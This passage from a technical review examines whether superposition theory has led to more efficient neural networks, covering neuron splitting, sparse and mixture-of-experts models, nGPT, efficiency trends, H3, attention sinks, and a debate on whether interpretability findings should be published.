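For α = 2 and s = 4, this is 1/128, which would leave fewer than two of the 224 collisions. But the formula is an approximation for large networks, and with only 32 inputs the exact expected number is about 0.5.

### Results on logical formulas

In an illustrative case with eight neurons and eight clauses, the dense network was right on 78.7% of test inputs, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, which removed almost half of the errors. Splitting along clauses, which requires knowing the true features, raised it to 99.4%.

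The collision formula can't explain why the clause-based split was better. That split puts four whole clauses into each of the 16 new neurons, which leaves 96 collisions, far more than the random split. But it ensures that eight neurons receive all four inputs of any given clause. After a random split, there is a 43% chance that no neuron receives all four, in which case the network must combine evidence for that clause from several neurons.

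Kong and colleagues prove that random splits keep every clause intact somewhere if the network is wide enough. For a 90% chance of success with eight clauses, their formula requires about 35 original neurons, but this network had only eight.

Measurements of feature capacity fit this explanation. In five trials with eight neurons and eight clauses, the total capacity, out of a possible 8, was 3.9 for dense networks, 7.0 for clause-based splits and 6.8 for random splits. Random splits were consistently less accurate than clause-based splits, even though they separated the features almost as well.

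The illustrative networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data before the split and 1,000 after it, compared with 25 before and 25 after in the main experiments. The table gives average accuracy over ten trials of a harder version with eight clauses, in which a trainable layer first mixes the inputs. For this version, the researchers used the dense network's weights to estimate which inputs belonged together.

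| Original neurons | Dense | Split by estimated features | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 16 | 87.1% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% |

The gain at eight neurons is much smaller than in the illustrative case, and estimating the features gave no advantage over random splits.

In eight-neuron networks without the mixing layer, the benefit of splitting grew up to about 16 clauses and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues suggest that beyond this point there are too many features to separate, even with the extra neurons.

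### Results on images

Nobody knows the true features of images, so Kong and colleagues grouped inputs whose weights in the dense network followed similar patterns and kept each group together. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the inputs were vectors from the pretrained vision model CLIP.

| Images | Original neurons | Dense | Split by estimated features | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
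| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 6 per layer | 13.0% | – | 13.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 16 per layer | 46.9% | – | 47.0% |

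The largest gains came from networks with far fewer neurons than usual. At 32 neurons on CIFAR-100, a four-way split matched a dense network that had about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. At 128 neurons, the gain was small.

The benefit of random splitting may not depend on width alone. With 25 neurons, it added 0.9 percentage points when the network had to distinguish 100 classes, but less than 0.2 points with 40 classes. Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains persist if the number of features grows along with the network. Language models are much wider than these networks, but they probably also represent many more features per neuron, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

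### How much of the gain requires knowing the features

On images, random splits captured essentially all of the measured gain. Kong and colleagues think their grouping method failed to find the true features, which they consider more likely than that knowing particular features is of little use. The illustrative logical formula supports their view, because using the true features there added another 10.7 percentage points. Better methods of recovering features might therefore improve the splits, although nobody has shown this on real data.

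Feature-based splits clearly beat random splits in one image experiment, where the network learned from raw CIFAR-100 images instead of CLIP vectors. With eight neurons and 512 inputs to the split layer, feature-based splits reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 14.9% for random splits. But the dense network scored 1.0%, no better than guessing, so its weights probably contained little information about image features.

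Something other than reduced interference could also explain the gains. A network with four hidden neurons must calculate the scores for all 100 classes from four numbers. Splitting each neuron in two gives the network eight numbers, which could help even if the features within each neuron interfered just as much.

A control experiment partly separates these explanations. Kong and colleagues built networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights as properly split networks, but let the copies of a neuron share inputs. With eight original neurons, these networks reached 64.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, keeping seven of the eight percentage points gained by proper splitting. With 32 original neurons, they reached 76.0%, slightly below the dense network, while proper splitting reached 77.1%. Separate inputs therefore mattered little in the narrowest networks but were essential for improving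 on the dense network in wider ones.

Superposition theory motivated the experiment and correctly predicted that splitting would help most when neurons were scarce. But the idea of widening a network without adding parameters is older than the toy models. Kong and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari that used random connections to test whether wider networks are better at the same number of parameters. In another experiment by Kong and colleagues, a generic procedure that didn't identify any features did better than the random splits. It repeatedly removed the smallest weights and restored others at random.

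So the reply is right that a better choice of width and sparsity can improve a network that gradient descent has already trained. There is much weaker evidence that making that choice requires a detailed map of the network's features.

### When sparse weights save time

The split networks have no more nonzero weights than the dense ones, but they aren't necessarily faster. Graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block don't save any time. The split networks also need some extra memory for the outputs of the additional neurons.

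Some Nvidia chips can exploit a regular pattern in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Kong and colleagues restricted a two-way split to this pattern and got 61.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.9% for an unrestricted random split and 53.9% for the dense network. They didn't measure the resulting speed or test their method on transformers, and they call it a proof of concept.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

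In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with mostly zero weights to make them easier to understand. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero.

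Making these transformers wider without increasing the number of nonzero weights improved their text prediction and made them easier to interpret. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' result. However, a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights can hold more information, because the positions of those weights also carry information. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, not much less than the 16 bits used to store a 16-bit weight's value. Splitting a neuron in two adds only about one bit per weight.

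To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a network, or circuit, that could still perform a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and to run than dense models of similar ability. Even this much sparsity did not remove superposition completely, because some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

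That penalty shows the benefit of dense weights on present hardware, but it overstates the benefit of sharing neurons in itself. When a processor runs the sparsest models as if they were dense, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications involve a zero. An ideal machine that skipped them could remove a penalty of up to 1,000-fold, so the sparse model might need no more useful arithmetic than the dense one. Elhage and colleagues had roughly this situation in mind when they doubted that superposition would be optimal if idle neurons required no computation.

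Such a machine may be unrealistic. Gao and colleagues expect sparse multiplication to remain significantly less efficient than dense multiplication on any hardware, because finding and moving scattered weights takes extra work. Their training method also adds to the inefficiency by leaving many neurons permanently inactive. A year later, Barez and colleagues reported that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more computation and that keeping the models interpretable is hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

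Less extreme sparsity may be useful in larger models. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) fitted one formula that predicts the loss of vision and language models from their sparsity, number of nonzero weights and amount of training data. The best sparsity rose with longer training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) examined language models that train repeatedly on a limited dataset. Sparse models could match the best dense model with fewer nonzero weights, and could also reach a lower loss than it did. Sparsity is therefore a plausible way to improve language models, but these results don't establish that it works by reducing interference.

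### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of the hardware problem by switching whole blocks of neurons on and off. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition than ordinary ones. If a block of neurons that handles Harry Potter can be switched off for scientific papers, there is less reason to share those neurons with other subjects.

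Elhage and colleagues didn't think this strengthened the case for using mixture-of-experts models to improve capabilities. They suggested instead that superposition might explain why these models had been less effective than people had hoped. Ordinary networks were presumably already exploiting much of the same sparsity by sharing neurons.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction with a version of the toy autoencoder in which a small trained router chose which experts handled each input. In the main comparison, 100 equally important features had to fit into 20 dimensions, either in one dense model or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The mixtures tended to store about one feature per dimension, and the dense model stored more. In both designs, the feature capacities added up to roughly the number of dimensions, so by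 that measure they packed features equally well.

However, the dense model had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by around 0.03 to 0.08, and the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. So superposition was an advantage when the total number of weights was fixed. But the mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input, so apart from the router they needed a quarter or less of the arithmetic. In smaller experiments that kept the number of active dimensions equal, adding experts lowered the average loss. So the better design depends on whether the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic is more limited.

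The measured drop in superposition as experts were added may partly come from how Chaudhari and colleagues defined their measure. It averages the features per dimension over the experts, weighted by how strongly the router uses each one, then divides by the number of experts active at once. If the router's weights already add up to 1, as the definition implies, a model with five active experts scores a fifth as high as a model with one active expert and the same average features per dimension. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the four-expert mixture, which had one active expert.

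Using routing to remove superposition entirely could require an enormous number of weights. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a design in which every possible combination of active features has its own expert, with a separate dimension for each feature. With 100 features and five active at once, this takes about 75 million experts, so a practical mixture of experts has to let different combinations share an expert.

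Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the predicted difference in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of code, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity of a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is probably devoted mostly to the concept. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using one neuron often did nearly as well as those using many, while in dense models they usually needed more.

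The difference was larger in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared when Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar total number of parameters but uses about seven times as many on each input. So a larger total size doesn't explain the result.

The test may exaggerate the difference, though. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer, and in the mixtures from any expert, which gave the mixtures more chances to yield a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the words the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90% of the words reaching an expert contained a concept, a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 0.95 out of 1 on their measure. Since neurons can respond to several concepts even when the feature directions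 are perpendicular, cleaner neurons are only indirect evidence of less superposition.

Overall, the evidence favours the 2022 prediction, but toy models with less superposition were not better for a given number of weights. Reducing superposition made sense as a way to save arithmetic, which is also the main reason developers use mixture-of-experts models.

### Keeping vectors on a sphere

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, changes the lengths of a network's vectors instead of its width or number of weights. It gives every internal vector and every vector in the weight matrices a length of 1. *nGPT* (2024) reported that this cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 4 to 20.

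Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who co-wrote the original paper, later tested the idea on larger models. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared normalized and ordinary versions of a mixture-of-experts design with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The largest normalized model reached the same validation loss as its ordinary counterpart with about half as many training tokens. After the same number of tokens, its loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary model. The normalized version took about 6% longer to process the same data, so overall it reached the same loss about 1.9 times as fast.

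That is still a large gain, but it comes from a whole training recipe. The two versions also used different optimizers and learning-rate schedules, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg had too little computing power to test every component separately. One optimizer change they did test reduced the tokens needed by 15% to 20%. They attribute most of the improvement to the normalization and the rest of the recipe combined. The follow-up isn't an independent replication, and it can't show how much normalization would help by itself.

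Liu and colleagues propose that nGPT works by encouraging superposition. This is doubtful for the output layer of language models, because the ordinary models they examined already represented every token there, so normalization could not add any.

nGPT also gives each token's score its own adjustable multiplier. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that the lengths of the output vectors play the same role in an ordinary transformer. The two designs can therefore produce exactly the same scores for a given final internal vector. Unit length changes how training moves through the available arrangements of token directions, but it doesn't add new ones.

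Loshchilov and Ginsburg explain the faster training in similar terms. When the lengths are fixed, the learning-rate schedule controls the size of each update more directly, and developers no longer have to balance the learning rate against weight decay. Their paper does not mention superposition, and the speedup itself is not evidence of better packing. In Liu and Gore's formula for the loss, a 21% lower data coefficient would halve the data needed at a fixed width and depth, with no change in the width term.

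Superposition might still contribute in the layers before the output. One could test this by adding normalization without changing the optimizer or schedule, then measuring whether the coefficient of the width term falls. If the coefficient stayed the same while training became faster, nGPT would be an example of better optimization rather than better packing.

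## The record: efficiency gains and what interpretability contributed

If a later network does the same job with fewer resources, the earlier one must have had room to improve. By this test, language models have had plenty of room. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of efficiency gains from better algorithms, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They imply that the resources needed for a given performance halve every six to eight months, which is about a three- to fourfold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of two- to sixfold a year for the efficiency of training compute.

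Models have also become more capable for their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured "capability density", the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number the given model has. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year.

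These gains refute the general claim that networks of a given date had little room to improve, but not the narrower claim that those networks already packed their features well, because data, optimizers and architecture can also raise efficiency. For example, Xiao and colleagues assume a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on several trillion would score a higher density even with the same architecture and equally good packing. Li's tests showed no clear rise in rare factual knowledge per parameter, where better packing should help most directly.

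### Where the efficiency gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most individual changes, such as a better activation function or optimizer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

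Two larger changes became more valuable as compute grew. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was the Chinchilla rule of training smaller models on more data.

When extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these experiments and some published estimates account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. The extrapolation starts from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the original estimate is still 6.5 times larger than this total.

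The Chinchilla rule is about how to divide a compute budget, not how features share dimensions. The transformer closed part of the architecture gap, perhaps by reducing how much packing was needed. An LSTM has to fit information about all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, while a transformer keeps separate vectors for them. Even a perfect arrangement of features within the LSTM's state would not have removed that bottleneck.

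Large gains have continued since the transformer. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The Muon optimizer came out of this contest.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Leading laboratories rarely publish their models' loss, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average cross-entropy loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

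overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At 0.91, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%. At 0.76, it gives about 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differed little. Anyone who had seen only those years might have concluded that pretraining was near its limit.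 A flat trend, including the one in knowledge per parameter, is therefore weak evidence that no headroom remains.

The faster fall isn't necessarily a gain in efficiency. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and additional compute at once. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

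The measurements may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, so a model that trained on more code might score better without improving as much elsewhere. The use of code may matter little, though, since Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and other material and got similar results from all three. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible problem with a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact.

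Better packing alone probably can't explain the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76. In Liu and Gore's formula, the width term makes up a third of the reducible loss when a developer divides compute optimally. If that holds for GPT-4, its width term was at most 0.30, and better packing would have had to cut it by at least half to lower the loss by 0.15. If more than 0.46 of GPT-4's loss was unavoidable, even eliminating the width term would not have been enough. This is only a rough check, because the formula comes from other models and text.

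Pretraining loss also misses some gains in ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

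Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open models came from such gains. For a given base-model loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) came without an improvement in the base model's loss. Better packing should lower that loss, so these gains are poor evidence that earlier models packed their features badly.

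### H3 and Hyena

The best-known design credited to interpretability is H3, a network layer that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention, which compares every token with every other token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models update a running summary as they process text. This takes much less computation on long texts, but these models were worse than attention-based models at predicting language.

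To find out why, Fu and colleagues drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They tested small models on two tasks that need this ability. In the induction-head task, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it might read "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and have to answer "2".

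Existing state space models did badly on these tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to solve them. In the example, the layer works as follows:

1. A short-term memory keeps the most recent tokens, so when "2" arrives, the layer still has a record that "a" came just before it.
2. Multiplying this record by the current input works as a gate, which lets "2" into a long-term memory because it followed "a".
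3. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases the stored "2".

The table shows accuracy on the two tasks and perplexity on web text, where lower is better. The perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
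| Gated State Spaces, another earlier model | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with transformers, which suggests that Fu and colleagues had identified a real weakness in recall. But the older Gated State Spaces design did almost as well as H3 once both had two attention layers. Identifying the weakness was valuable, but adding a little ordinary attention provided most of the same benefit.

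Hyena, a later architecture, built on H3. *Interpretability externalities case study* reports that Hyena's designers thanked "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The case study predicted that this type of architecture probably wouldn't become the state of the art.

Neither design replaced the transformer, but both had successors. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3's fast convolution software as a direct ancestor of later programs that run state space models efficiently on graphics processors. The main remaining limitation it identifies in designs like H3 is that they update their memory by the same rule for every token. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets the rule depend on the token. Gu and Dao simplified H3's design and also tested their model on an induction-head task. Nvidia and IBM have since released language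 models that combine Mamba-type layers with attention. A successor to Hyena forms the basis of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

Interpretability research therefore seems to have influenced some models in practical use, although it is impossible to measure how much it contributed. That influence came from studying how attention moves information between positions in a text. H3 doesn't use any theory of how features overlap within a layer, so its success only indirectly supports the idea that a theory of superposition would improve networks.

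### Attention sinks and outlier values

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that interpretability has contributed much more than its critics admit. His examples include the state space models H3 and BASED, and a 2013 method for showing what image classifiers respond to, which led to a better classifier. He also cites research on attention sinks and outlier values, and the extra "register tokens" that improved vision transformers.

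An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention even though its content is unimportant. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Trained models often use the first token for this. If a program deletes the oldest tokens to save memory during a long conversation, it deletes the sink too, and the model's predictions can collapse. Keeping the first few tokens largely prevents this.

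OpenAI built a related solution into gpt-oss, a pair of open models it released in August 2025. Each attention head has a learned value that lets the head give little attention to all tokens, and OpenAI's model card cites research on attention sinks. So at least one finding about the internal behaviour of transformers has reached a major developer's models.

Outlier values are activations far larger than the rest. They often occur in the same few dimensions, and they make quantization harder. Suppose one value reaches 100 while the others lie between −1 and 1. An 8-bit format with 127 steps on each side of zero then needs steps of about 0.8, so every ordinary value rounds to −0.8, 0 or 0.8. Storing the few outlier dimensions more precisely lets the 8-bit format use much finer steps for the rest.

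This example supports the idea that knowing a network's activations can improve compression. But the method needs only the size of the values in each dimension, not the directions of individual features. It therefore resembles pruning methods such as Wanda, which also work without a theory of superposition.

Potts and the critics disagree partly over what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis of how networks behave, even when it relies on intuition and trial and error. By that definition, the field has contributed to many standard components, including better ways of encoding a token's position. If the term covers only attempts to reverse-engineer a network's features and circuits, the field has contributed to far fewer.

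### Should interpretability researchers publish?

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a 2023 analysis of whether publishing interpretability research could speed up AI capabilities. They reasoned that understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, but that most advances in AI had come from high-level insights and trial and error. They thought research on the inner workings of particular networks had been decisive in very few of them.

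Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that this record might reflect the weakness of existing interpretability methods. Tools good enough to help make AI safe would probably also help make it more capable. They recommended first sharing findings that could greatly advance AI capabilities with a few trusted people, and publishing low-risk work widely.

In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Chan didn't take this as proof that publishing was safe. Because so few new ideas of any kind last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a large effect. For example, if one such design in twenty succeeded, there would still be a 60% chance that the first ten all failed.

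Another commenter considered interpretability harmful overall, arguing that new findings would tend to help capabilities more than safety, because safety is the harder problem and fewer people work on it. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach could be very valuable for a safety problem that has none.

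Some researchers expect the risk to grow as understanding deepens. One contributor to the 2023 discussion thought that aligning AI would require understanding language models well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without numerical optimization. They also thought that this level of understanding would carry a high risk of massive capability gains. But the discussion also included the observation that more interpretable networks are often less capable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, a later example, were easier to understand but needed far more computation.

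Events since 2023 support parts of both positions. Attention sinks and the successors of H3 weaken the claim that no finding about transformers' inner workings has reached practical models. But these findings account for little of the efficiency gain that researchers have traced, and none of them came from superposition research.

Faster AI research could change how much it matters to publish a theory of superposition. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that AI itself would contribute to them. If AI systems could test many new designs cheaply, a published theory might lead to a better network much sooner. But the systems might also find the same design without the theory, which would make publication matter less.

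### Superposition research and production models

No designers of a production model are known to have credited superposition research. The closest practical test is Kong and colleagues' method of spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which remains a proof of concept. Four years have passed since Elhage and colleagues published their toy models of superposition, whereas research on induction heads led to the H3 architecture within a year. This counts somewhat against the idea that superposition research offers easy efficiency gains.

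It is still weak evidence, partly because laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. A laboratory that had found a more efficient way to arrange features would have a much stronger reason to keep it private. It might also describe the result only as a better optimizer or architecture, without mentioning the research behind it.

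The theory may also be too young to have had much effect. Researchers still can't list all the features in a language model or calculate the lowest loss its width allows, so a designer has no reliable way to find and remove wasted capacity. The lack of a successful application so far could mean there is little to gain, or that nobody yet knows enough to try.
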